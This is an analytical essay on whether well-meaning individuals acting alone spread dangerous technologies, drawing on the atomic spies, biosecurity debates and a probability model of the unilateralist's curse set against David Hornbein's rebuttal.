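# Do Well-Meaning People Acting Alone Spread Dangerous Technologies?

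## The question and the distinctions it needs

Dangerous technologies can spread between countries or laboratories in many ways. Governments steal them from each other, companies hire away each other's engineers, and occasionally an insider gives one away for no reward, believing the world will be better for it.

Theodore Hall seems to have done this in 1944. He was 19, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory designing the first atomic bombs, and he worried about what might follow if only the United States had the weapon. According to a book covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he met his old Harvard roommate in New Mexico late that year and gave him a piece of paper describing implosion, a new way of setting off a bomb. The roommate took it to a Soviet officer in New York. Hall never admitted to any specific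 act of espionage, but in his seventies he wrote that he had contemplated a brief meeting with a Soviet agent to help prevent an American monopoly.

How much of the spread of dangerous technologies comes from people like Hall, and under what conditions? Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave a reason to expect a lot: when many well-meaning people can each take a harmful step alone, the step gets taken too often (the "unilateralist's curse"). David Hornbein (2020), in the blog post *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, answered that people already understand the harms of technologies that warrant particular caution, such as weapons, and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". A third view is that there is no general answer, because it depends on who else could have acted and who would use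 the result. The disagreement is partly about history and partly a result of people using the same words for different things.

### Well-meaning, independent, spread

A well-meaning actor, or altruist, is a person or group acting mainly for what they believe is the common good, and not for profit, for power or on orders. This definition falls between two others. Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that everyone cares only about the common good, a standard few real people would meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Altruism* describes a weak sense in which an act is altruistic if concern for others is any part of the reason for it. That sense covers almost everybody, including an arms dealer who sells weapons partly because he sincerely thinks they will make his customers safer.

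The encyclopedia entry also helps with some borderline cases. Altruism doesn't require sacrifice. A sick man who lets the box office give his theatre ticket to someone else is acting for that person and loses nothing. Devotion to a subject is different from concern for people. Someone can love a great novel and want it to have worthy readers while caring very little how those readers' lives go, and a physicist who publishes a risky result because it is beautiful is much the same. A good motive also doesn't make an act right, so Hall may have meant well and still been wrong to do what he did.

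Independent, or unilateral, action means acting on one's own judgment when others who could do the same have not agreed to it. The actor can be a whole nation. In one hypothetical case from Bostrom and colleagues, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air; nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. Hornbein uses "unilateral" more broadly, for anything done without the consent of society at large. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. Both defied the society around them, but neither spread a dangerous technology. The narrower sense is more useful for this question, because if we counted every brave dissenter in history, we would find that unilateral action does a lot of good but learn little about bombs or viruses.

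Spread, or diffusion, means that more actors gain the ability to make or use a technology, or that they gain it sooner. The first person to build a technology therefore spreads it, because the number of actors who can make it rises from zero to one. A leak that lets a country get a weapon two years earlier than it otherwise would also counts as spread.

Much of what people release is knowledge. Hall, for example, handed over information on paper rather than plutonium. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) supplied the standard term for this danger. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He set aside false information, though it can also do damage.

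### Making, disclosing and warning

Well-meaning people can spread a technology by making it, disclosing it or warning about it, and the last is easy to overlook.

People sometimes make dangerous things without meaning to. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations added a single gene to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains the worry that the same change might help smallpox, a related virus, escape its vaccine. Making something can also help others even if the maker keeps the details private. Bostrom points out that merely showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can raise the chance that someone else will succeed in copying it.

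Using a technology is close to making it, but the two can differ. Gene drives pass an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half, so the gene spreads through a wild population. One scientist might release an organism with a gene drive, as Bostrom and colleagues note, and another might publish the instructions for making one. Only publishing gives other people a new ability, but a released organism spreads by itself, which may be worse.

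Hall's case involves disclosure, and disclosures vary in how specific they are. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to start work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had only an idea to share. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project, according to Bostrom and colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

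A warning can do harm even if it contains nothing new. An enemy has to search through countless ways of hurting people, and an expert who announces which one is the most alarming shortens that search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons were useful and started its own programme. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to try it. Both examples show that a warning can backfire, but neither involves a lone altruist, since states negotiated the treaty together and the American concern was hardly one person's decision. It is much less clear how often an individual's warning has the same effect. Staying silent can also do harm, because people cannot prepare for a danger they have never heard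 of. Some experts thought it was useful to publish the mousepox paper because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough against an altered smallpox.

### What people knew about the harm

Hornbein's claim covers only harms that are "widely understood", so testing it means sorting cases by what people knew. A harm is widely understood when most of the people able to act agree that it exists and roughly how large it is. The harm from nuclear weapons is the clearest example, at least since Hiroshima.

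Experts disagree about other harms. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier reported that he had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal in his laboratory. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. An American advisory board recommended against publishing his work and a similar study from another laboratory. Supporters of publication said knowing the mutations would help health agencies watch for them in the wild, while opponents said a published sequence would make a malicious person's job much easier. Seven years later Lewis and colleagues judged the arguments largely unresolved.

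There are also harms that hardly anyone foresees. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". Rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

This sorting has to be based on what people believed at the time, because hindsight makes disasters look predictable. If nobody around Austin saw the danger either, he was not overruling anyone's better judgment, and requiring him to heed his peers would probably not have saved the grasslands.

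The other caution, which matters more for the argument, is that people can agree about a harm and still disagree about what to do. Hall knew what an atomic bomb was for, and so did the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine that pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. The staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but thought nuclear secrecy was the greater evil. A shared understanding of the danger may well make such people rarer, but it cannot rule them out, because they weigh the danger against something else.

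### Three ways to matter

A well-meaning person who spreads a dangerous technology might make a difference in three ways. The technology might never have arrived without them. It might have arrived later, in which case we need to estimate the counterfactual delay, which is how much longer it would have taken if they had held back. Or it might not have reached someone who now has it.

People have long talked past each other on this. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), replying to readers of his essay *Why spy?*, describes an argument from the late 1940s over whether atomic secrecy had any point. Scientists who opposed it said that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work, and that everybody had known this since Hiroshima. Generals such as Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought secrecy would delay other countries, because they would have to reinvent many industrial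 tricks and each one would take money and months. They could both be right, since the scientists were talking about whether other countries could get a bomb and the generals about when. Similarly, Hall may have affected when the Soviet Union got a bomb even if he made no difference to whether it ever got one. Wellerstein thinks the time that the spies saved is quite difficult to quantify, partly because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves.

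Who can get a technology depends on the technology. Lewis and colleagues observe that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software. A leaked bomb design therefore has few possible users. Governments might learn nothing new from a published recipe for something cheap to make, so publication would not change the date of its invention, but it could let thousands of people make something they could never have worked out alone.

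### Motive, and what to compare it with

All of this assumes that we can tell who is well-meaning, and often we can't, or not with much confidence. Wellerstein thinks the usual shorthand for why people spy (money, ideology, coercion, ego) is useful for generalising about cases but not for understanding any one person's reasons. Harry Gold, who carried papers for some of the spies, took little money, had no very strong political views and was under no threat; he seems to have wanted people to like him. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, was a committed Communist who had risked his life for the cause as a student. He presumably believed that communism was good for humanity, but he was also serving a party and a foreign state. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that makes him an altruist, and any count of cases will depend on such judgments.

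Hall looks like the best candidate, but even his case is doubtful. Most of what we know about his reasons comes from what he said decades later, when, as Wellerstein notes, it was easier to talk about the balance of power than it would have been in 1944. Wellerstein suspects that Hall's ego as a clever teenager had a lot to do with his decision. But Hall's wife, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, remembered that when she asked him in 1947, he said he had feared the United States might turn "very reactionary" after the war and use a nuclear monopoly to dictate to everyone else. If her memory is accurate, he did not invent this explanation in old age, though her account is also a later recollection and she had good reason to be kind to him.

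Larger samples are of limited help. Katherine Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015*, studied 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences, a set that starts too late to include Hall. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or after, 68% received no payment and 60% volunteered. Money was a motive for only 28%, down from 45% among those who began in the 1980s. The next most common motive was divided loyalties, at 22%, followed by grievance and the wish to please someone. None of these is concern for the common good, so the unpaid majority can't be assumed to be idealists. Her cases also cover secrets of every kind, most of them unrelated to dangerous technology.

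Motives can also change, or turn out to have been mixed from the start. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued its leaders, accusing them of abandoning its mission, which the Associated Press summarised in *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) as being an altruistic steward of the technology. At the trial, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed a stake worth nearly $30 billion. Lawyers also produced his private journal. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026), by Dorothy Atkins, reports that he wrote the question in its title there, days after telling Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI's side said Musk was suing to help his own AI company. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide who was sincere, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects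 Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026), by Ana Maria Constantin, reports that by December 2026 a memo from Brockman had made revenue the company's "north star" ahead of a planned stock market listing. None of this proves that the founders were insincere in 2015, but it does suggest classifying particular acts, as of the time people did them, rather than giving a person or company one permanent label.

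To judge how much altruists contribute to the spread of technology, we also need a comparison, and the natural one is with states and firms pursuing their own interests. They spread technology all the time without any help from altruists. Bostrom writes that a government that develops a weapon creates something for enemy spies to steal and enemy officers to observe, and may end up fighting its own inventions. Companies take apart each other's products and recruit each other's staff. If a technology would have reached the same places at about the same time through those channels, the altruist who released it changed little. These channels also overlap with the altruist's. Hall supplied a page of notes, but a Soviet officer had to be there to receive it, and a state had to be willing to pay for a bomb.

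## The case that well-meaning actors are a real source of spread

States and companies spread dangerous technology because they gain from it. It is less obvious why well-meaning people would add much to this, since presumably most of them would stop if they expected to cause a disaster. Bostrom and colleagues' explanation depends more on how many people can act than on their character. If several sincere and sensible people can each take a step alone, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to have overestimated the step's value.

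One of their hypothetical cases shows how this could happen. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery may help other people develop defences, or it may help someone build a terrible weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The scientist who talked need not be more reckless than his colleagues in general, since he may simply have had the most favourable view of publication in this case.

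### The model

Suppose N people could each take the same step, such as publishing the recipe for a virus. The step's true value to the common good is V*, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each person's estimate of V* equals V* plus a random error, and each person takes the step if their estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that any one error is x or less.

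If the step is harmful, a person holds back as long as their error is no larger than −V*, which is how much they would have to overestimate the step for it to look good. The probability of this is F(−V*). Everybody escapes the harm only if all N people hold back, and because the errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is therefore

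P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues tried this with errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose V* is −1, so that the harm is about as big as a typical error. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With two people the probability that somebody goes ahead is 29%, with four it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%, although each of the five is exactly as careful as the one was. The same formula gives these probabilities for worse steps and larger groups:

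| True value of the step | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |

A value of −3 means a harm three times as large as the typical error in people's estimates, so a step belongs lower in the table if it is more harmful or if people are better at judging it. With five people and a very clear danger, the curse almost disappears, but with a hundred people it starts to come back. The formula doesn't show which row a bomb design or a viral sequence belongs in, so the model can't establish how much spread well-meaning people cause. It does give a reason to expect some, and to expect more as more people become able to act.

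*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proved that the chance of at least one actor going ahead (P) climbs towards 1 as the number of actors (N) grows, with one exception. If errors have a maximum size and the harm is larger than that, nobody ever misjudges badly enough to act. The proof is short, because the chance that everyone holds back is a number below 1 raised to the power N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. It's hard to believe that human misjudgment has a strict maximum, but for some extremely harmful steps a large enough error is so unlikely that it might as well have one.

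Extra people also take good steps that others wrongly pass up, but this benefit soon runs out and is smaller than the harm they do. If V* is +1, a single person misses the opportunity 16% of the time, while five people all miss it only about once in 10,000 times, so adding more people can hardly help. If a group faces two possible steps, one worth +1 and the other −1, one person deciding alone gains 0.68 on average from the pair. Five people acting independently gain 0.42, and twenty gain only 0.03, even though all of them are trying to help.

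The problem is worse when nobody can undo the step. A published virus sequence, for example, can't be made secret again. Bostrom and colleagues note that reversible mistakes also do harm, because people waste effort reversing them and may even end up repeatedly undoing each other's actions.

In the model, the step either happens or doesn't, but a similar problem affects timing. The blog post *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which is about groups campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, points out that if you act well before everyone else would have, you have probably acted too early. Suppose there is a best date to release some technology, perhaps because defences will be ready by then, and people's guesses at it are typically off by two years. On average, the earliest of five guesses will be about 2.3 years too early, and the earliest of twenty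 about 3.7 years. So even if a technology was bound to spread eventually, well-meaning people could make it spread sooner than it should.

### Bad motives and biased estimates are unnecessary

Everyone in the model wants only the common good, so selfishness can't explain the 58%. People usually blame a harmful release on greed or delusion, and both do happen. But removing the selfish people from a laboratory would leave the problem in place among those who remained.

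The estimates in the model are also right on average. Each person is as likely to be too gloomy about a step as too hopeful, and the group leans towards action only because gloomy people cannot cancel what a hopeful person does. A general tendency towards optimism would make things worse, but that is a separate problem that would also affect someone deciding alone. There is some reason to expect such optimism, because people tend to overrate their own ideas.

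General pessimism would help, but only up to a point. If everyone undervalued every step by 1, a step with a true value of −1 would look like −2 on average, and at least one person in a group of twenty would still take it 37% of the time. The 2013 paper acknowledges that the curse could even be useful in a group of pessimists, because some good things would get done that the group would otherwise have rejected, but it suggests that this is probably rare.

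### Auctions and juries

Economists have long known about a closely related problem called the winner's curse. In an auction for something whose value is uncertain, such as the right to drill for oil, each bidder estimates the value and the highest bidder wins. If the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably overestimated and may well pay too much. The winner's curse also gets worse with more bidders.

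People do make this mistake. In an experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, buyers made offers to sellers. A seller who knows what the item is worth will accept only a high enough offer, so an accepted offer is bad news about the item's value. Buyers offered 3.78 on average, according to *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), when fully rational ones would have offered about 3.00. In a version where ignoring the bad news made no difference, they offered 2.03, almost exactly the right amount, so the high offers weren't simply due to overexcitement. Eyster and Rabin suggested in *Cursed Equilibrium* that people underestimate how much other people's actions reflect what those people know.

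The same blind spot would be dangerous in a laboratory. A scientist who notices that nobody has published a certain result may think that nobody has got round to it, when in fact several colleagues have decided against it. Experiments on this kind of decision are more direct evidence than auctions. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) found that people usually do act alone too often, though the fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome holds some of them back. Someone who overbids at an auction also loses their own money and may learn to be more careful, whereas most of the harm from a disastrous publication falls on strangers.

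In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, and approaches certainty, if the members are equally competent, make errors independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Larger groups can be wiser when they vote but more dangerous when their members act alone, because a vote follows the middle opinion while independent action follows the most extreme one. The five people from before each have a 16% chance of misjudging a step worth −1. If they vote, the majority gets it wrong about 3% of the time. If each of them acts alone, somebody goes ahead 58% of the time, even though they have the same information and intentions in both cases.

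### When one person can block

By the same arithmetic, one person's mistake can also block a good step. Suppose a step is worth +1 but needs all five people to agree. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them stops it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a dead god whom the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he had to stay.

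The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. If they all wanted the same thing and judged no better than the people in the example, they would block more than half of modestly good resolutions. In practice, they often use vetoes to protect their own interests, but they tend to defend those vetoes by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements and argued that the resolution would get in the way of peace talks. Some of these arguments may be sincere.

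Releasing a dangerous technology can also be a way of blocking, because secrecy depends on everyone who knows the secret and any one of them can veto it by publishing. Requiring everyone's consent before publication would solve this, but it would also let the most nervous scientist in the field suppress results that could save lives. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, made the related point that how an organisation arranges its decisions affects whether it tends to accept bad projects or reject good ones. If any one manager can approve a project, the firm will accept too many, and if every manager has to sign, it will accept too few. The remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, the principle of conformity, therefore covers both mistakes. Under it, people would take or block steps alone less often, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

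### When the argument applies

The argument requires several conditions to hold, at least roughly. The people involved must share a goal, and each must be able to act regardless of what the others do. Each must decide based on their own judgment of the step's value, and their errors must be at least partly independent. The step's value must not depend on who takes it.

If people have different goals, one of them may still do something that most of the others hate, but that is an ordinary conflict of interest. Sharing information might not help, because the person who acted may have understood the consequences and wanted them.

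The power to act alone is a matter of degree. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organisations that each judge a difficult question correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is about 35%, so if any one can act, there is a 65% chance that somebody makes the mistake. If it takes two of them to act, the chance that at least two make the mistake is about 26%. Requiring a second organisation greatly reduces the risk, but leaves it at more than twice the error rate of a single organisation.

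Independence is the condition that real groups are most likely to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have read the same evidence and learned the same methods. Shared mistakes make juries less reliable, but they weaken the curse. If all five people in the original example made the same error, they would behave like one person and go ahead 16% of the time. If half of the variation in their errors came from a shared source, the probability would be about 41%, compared with 58% when the errors are independent. So the curse still affects scientists who trained together and read the same journals, but less strongly.

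In reality, the outcome often depends on who acts. The blog post argues that this makes the curse more harmful, because less reliable people will go ahead with bad ideas more often and will probably carry them out worse. This seems right for a political campaign, which a clumsy organiser can easily wreck. Who acts matters less for a published recipe, which works equally well whether a careful or a careless person released it.

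Few of Bostrom and colleagues' examples meet all of these conditions. The HIV case does, but it is hypothetical. In another example, any of twenty nations could cool the planet alone, but a hot country and a cold one may want different things. Among the real cases, Joseph Rotblat's decision to tell his colleagues that an atomic bomb might be possible fits quite well. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and it's plausible that some of them had also chosen to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

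Gene drives are another good fit, since biologists disagree about their risks and several could release an altered organism or publish the method. Two other cases fit less well. The staff of *The Progressive* meant well when they published how the hydrogen bomb works, but the governments that had kept it secret were not acting only for humanity's benefit. Thomas Austin, like many others, could import rabbits without anyone's permission, but he did it so that he could hunt them.

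News organisations probably face this kind of decision more often than anyone else. Several may know the name of a murder suspect the police haven't charged, and any one of them can make it public, even if the rest think that would prejudice the trial. But they are also competing for readers, so it's hard to know how much of the publicity comes from honest disagreement. The examples make it plausible that the curse operates in real life, but they don't show how often, because they were chosen as illustrations and nobody can count the harmful steps that people considered and didn't take.

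### Why there may be more of it in future

Technologies usually get cheaper and easier to use, which increases N. This raises the probability that somebody makes a mistake, even if the stakes stay the same and people are just as sensible as before. In the table, a step worth −2 is fairly unlikely to happen when five people can take it, but very likely when a hundred can. Armstrong (2016) argued in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that if most cities could afford to cool the planet and each decided independently, one would almost certainly start, even if most of the world thought it was a terrible idea.

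Biology may be moving in this direction. Lewis and colleagues expect risks from hazardous information in biotechnology to become more common, and they note that scientists have strong reasons to share what they find. Funders increasingly require them to make their data public, and papers they withhold seldom help them get tenure. These incentives affect altruists as well as biologists who would publish something dangerous for the sake of a career. Altruists may find it easier to believe that publication is for the best when it would also get them a job.

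Attitudes to independence have changed too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that before the Enlightenment, scholars deferred so much to the Church and other authorities that the curse may have done some good, by pushing them towards the right amount of independent thought. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so there may be little deference left for the curse to offset. This is plausible, but it is a guess about several centuries of intellectual history, and they offer it only as a possibility.

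Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks society already handles many situations of this kind. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should normally pass it on for further testing, even if other researchers would have dropped it, because later tests exist largely to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, most people who start companies are too optimistic, and it's good for everyone else that they try. He also finds it very unlikely that the lone city would go ahead over the objections of the whole world, because countries would negotiate first.

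Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such check exists. In the 1920s governments were not set up to regulate pollution, so nobody could have stopped leaded petrol if its designer had misjudged it. New technologies usually arrive before there are rules for them. Rare catastrophes are also a problem because there is little past experience to learn from, so experts rely on theories and their estimates differ widely. Larger errors make it more likely that somebody will go ahead, as the table shows. Armstrong's example, in 2016, of a technology that is new, poorly regulated and capable of a rare catastrophe was future artificial intelligence.

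## The case that they are a minor factor where the danger is well understood

David Hornbein answers the unilateralist's curse, a statistical argument, mostly by appealing to history and common sense. He posted his reply in April 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where people sometimes cited the curse to talk others out of risky projects. He argues that acting alone has mostly done good and that strong pressures already discourage it, so a principle of conformity would be "just one more source of drag on progress".

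He also claims that altruists add little where people already understand the harm, as with weapons. This claim bears most directly on the spread of dangerous technology, but he gives it one sentence and no evidence. It is also unclear whether he means that altruists who understand a danger rarely spread it, or that some do but states and companies spread much more. The model of the curse can help us judge whether understanding a danger makes people hold back, but comparing altruists with everyone else requires looking at the history of each technology.

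### Mavericks who were right

Besides Semmelweis and Tubman, Hornbein's examples are Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, and Oskar Schindler, the German businessman who saved more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. None of the four spread a dangerous technology. But if people who defy their peers are usually right, that would be some reason to trust a person who wants to publish a bomb design against the judgment of their peers.

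Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. In their 2013 draft, they admit that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the sun, and they call this "embarrassing for our argumentation". They cut Galileo from the published version, as Hornbein points out, but kept the admission that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better if everyone in the past had followed the principle.

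Such examples can mislead because people remember the mavericks who were right. Suppose 1,000 people defy expert opinion and only 50 are right. If all 50 become famous, along with 1% of those who were wrong, we will remember about five times as many people who were right as people who were wrong, even though 95% of the group were mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues think something like this may have happened, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme than the failures.

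But that wouldn't show that acting alone has done more harm than good. If the rare successes are extreme enough, they can outweigh many failures, as one good antibiotic can make up for hundreds of useless drugs. Most failed mavericks also did little damage, since their theories were wrong and people ignored them. Technologies that could kill millions are different, because the rare extreme outcome may be a disaster.

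A commenter on Hornbein's post raises a different objection, that some of the heroic cases aren't examples of the curse because the people involved didn't share a goal. The commenter points out that the Church did not share the values of Galileo's modern admirers, and that many of the officials who never leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. The same is true of two of Hornbein's heroes. Tubman's opponents wanted to keep people enslaved and Schindler's wanted to murder Jews, so neither group had made an honest mistake about the common good. It can clearly be right to defy people with bad aims, but we learn little from that about when to defy well-meaning colleagues.

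Semmelweis and Petrov fit the model better. Other doctors presumably wanted their patients to live, and Petrov's superiors presumably didn't want to start a nuclear war by mistake. But neither case is much like publishing the sequence of a virus, because a hospital could try handwashing and give it up if it didn't work, and Petrov was refusing to trigger a response.

### Luck or too much deference

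Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 draft gives two explanations of how the historical record could favour people who acted alone even if the unilateralist's curse is a serious problem. The two explanations lead to different advice for people today.

One explanation for the success of past mavericks is luck. A gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll may still win. Bostrom and colleagues argue that such luck could last for centuries if the bets were not independent. If each bet has a 40% chance of winning, someone who makes 100 independent bets has less than a 2% chance of winning more than half of them. If all 100 depend on the same roll, the chance of winning every one is 40%. Perhaps the mavericks were in effect all making one bet, that science and innovation would be good for people, and happened to win it. If so, their success gives us no reason to keep acting as they did, and we should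 adopt the principle of conformity.

Luck seems unlikely to explain very much. Centuries of useful medicine and engineering don't look like the result of one lucky chance, and one could dismiss almost any good record the same way. Bostrom and colleagues left the luck explanation out of the published paper. Still, a commenter on Hornbein's post again raised the idea that past success might not continue. If the inventor of the machine gun had held back, the commenter wrote, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could end human history or make it permanently safer. In that case, a long run of harmless or useful inventions is weak evidence about the next one, because we might not be able to recover from a mistake.

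Another commenter replied that people in every age could have made the same claim, and that humanity survived bronze, gunpowder and new trade routes even though each threatened the existing order. This is a fair warning against assuming that our time is special. But nobody could have killed most of the world's population with bronze. Our survival so far is also limited evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to look back on a disaster that killed everyone. The case for extra caution is strongest for technologies that could cause huge, irreversible harm, and it doesn't justify treating every new invention that way.

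The other explanation is that people in the past deferred too much to authority, and the curse partly offset this. If people still defer too much, removing the curse could make things worse, which Bostrom and colleagues compare to putting a nice new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right. If they don't, the curse no longer offsets anything and we should try to remove it.

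Hornbein thinks the pressures to conform obviously still exist and always will. He mentions Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. He also lists people's loyalty to their friends and their own side, punishments that range from execution to lost funding, and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. That difficulty isn't really a pressure to conform, since groups face it too. The other pressures are real, but they vary a lot between fields. For example, an engineer may go to prison for leaking a classified weapon design, whereas publishing a risky result may get a biologist promoted.

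Armstrong adds that we should expect these pressures to be strongest where the danger is familiar, because institutions adapt to past problems and take steps to stop them happening again. Governments have had many decades to build secrecy laws, security clearances and export controls around nuclear weapons, so Hornbein may well be right that few altruists get the chance to spread them. This is less reassuring for new technologies, because institutions have had little time to adapt to them.

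### How much caution is enough

The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree. If so, adding a deliberate principle of conformity would make them conform too much.

In the model, for five people considering a step worth −1 to do no worse than one person deciding alone, such an instinct would have to make each of them hold back unless the step seemed to be worth at least 0.83. Suppose they already do this, then read about the curse and add the same amount of caution again. The chance that all five pass up a good step, worth +1, would rise from 1.5% to about 23%. So Hornbein's worry about drag on progress is reasonable if the instinct is already that strong.

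But the right amount of caution depends on how many people could act. With 100 people, each would have to wait until the step seemed to be worth about 1.92. Someone who is the only person able to act needs no extra caution, and if he applied the 0.83 rule anyway, he would miss 43% of steps worth +1 instead of 16%. An instinct is unlikely to track these differences, especially since people often don't know how many others could act, so it is probably too strong in some situations and too weak in others.

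Requiring agreement also has drawbacks that don't appear in the model. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) argues that deliberation takes time, and that a project can fail because one essential party refuses to cooperate. These problems affect good and bad projects alike. By contrast, laws mostly burden people who break them, and potential victims can often protect themselves, for example with locks or cryptography. The essay therefore favours checks that burden only harmful actions. Hornbein similarly closes by advising people who want to stop something to point to its specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule.

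This seems like good advice for most of life. It works less well for catastrophes, because nobody can protect themselves from a new virus that has no vaccine, and no fine could compensate for a pandemic. It also doesn't help when people disagree about the specific harms. *Against Multilateralism* acknowledges that technology produces weapons as well as solving problems, and that whether we should want people to get things done more easily depends on which threats worry us.

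### What shared understanding does to the numbers

Hornbein's claim about weapons fits the model, because people who understand a harm better should make smaller errors in judging it. In the earlier example of five people considering a step worth −1, suppose shared evidence halves their typical error. The chance that any particular one of them misjudges the step then falls from 16% to about 2%, and the chance that somebody goes ahead falls from 58% to 11%. If the error halves again, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls to about one in 6,000. Better evidence lowers the risk even if the people become no kinder or more obedient.

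Large numbers of people can undo this improvement. If a harm is three times as large as the typical error, the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead is only 0.7%, but with a thousand people it is 74%. The same formula gives the number of people it takes before there is an even chance that somebody acts:

| Size of the harm compared with the typical error | People needed for an even chance that somebody acts |
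|---|---|
| The same | 4 |
| 2 times | 30 |
| 3 times | about 510 |
| 4 times | about 22,000 |
| 5 times | about 2.4 million |

The numbers in the right-hand column grow so fast that a modest improvement in understanding can offset a large increase in the number of people. Moving from three times to four, for example, offsets a more than fortyfold increase. This supports Hornbein's view. If only a few hundred people know how to make something terrible, and nearly all of them see clearly that it is terrible, the curse should rarely occur.

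However, the figures in the lower rows depend heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Real groups may include a few people whom no amount of shared evidence will persuade. If one person in a thousand would approve of publishing anything at all, a group of a thousand has a 63% chance that somebody publishes, however well the rest understand the danger. In a group of five the chance is only 0.5%, so Hornbein's claim still seems to hold for small groups. Whether it holds for large groups depends on how common such people are, which we can't learn from the model.

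It also matters how people came to agree. A commenter on Hornbein's post imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on a topic from the same guru. Their agreement is no more reliable than the guru's judgment. Experts who all trust the same alarming paper will likewise rarely act against their shared opinion, but that opinion may be wrong, and someone who defies it may benefit everyone. The commenter therefore recommends that people form their own views but combine them before taking important actions.

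### Understanding the danger and acting anyway

In the model, people misjudge a step's total value, which includes its benefits, so understanding the harm removes only some of the error. Suppose half of the variation in the five people's errors comes from misjudging the harm and half from misjudging the benefit. If they learn exactly how large the harm is, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead falls only from 58% to 34%. The staff of *The Progressive* may be an example, since learning more about what hydrogen bombs do would hardly have changed their view of nuclear secrecy.

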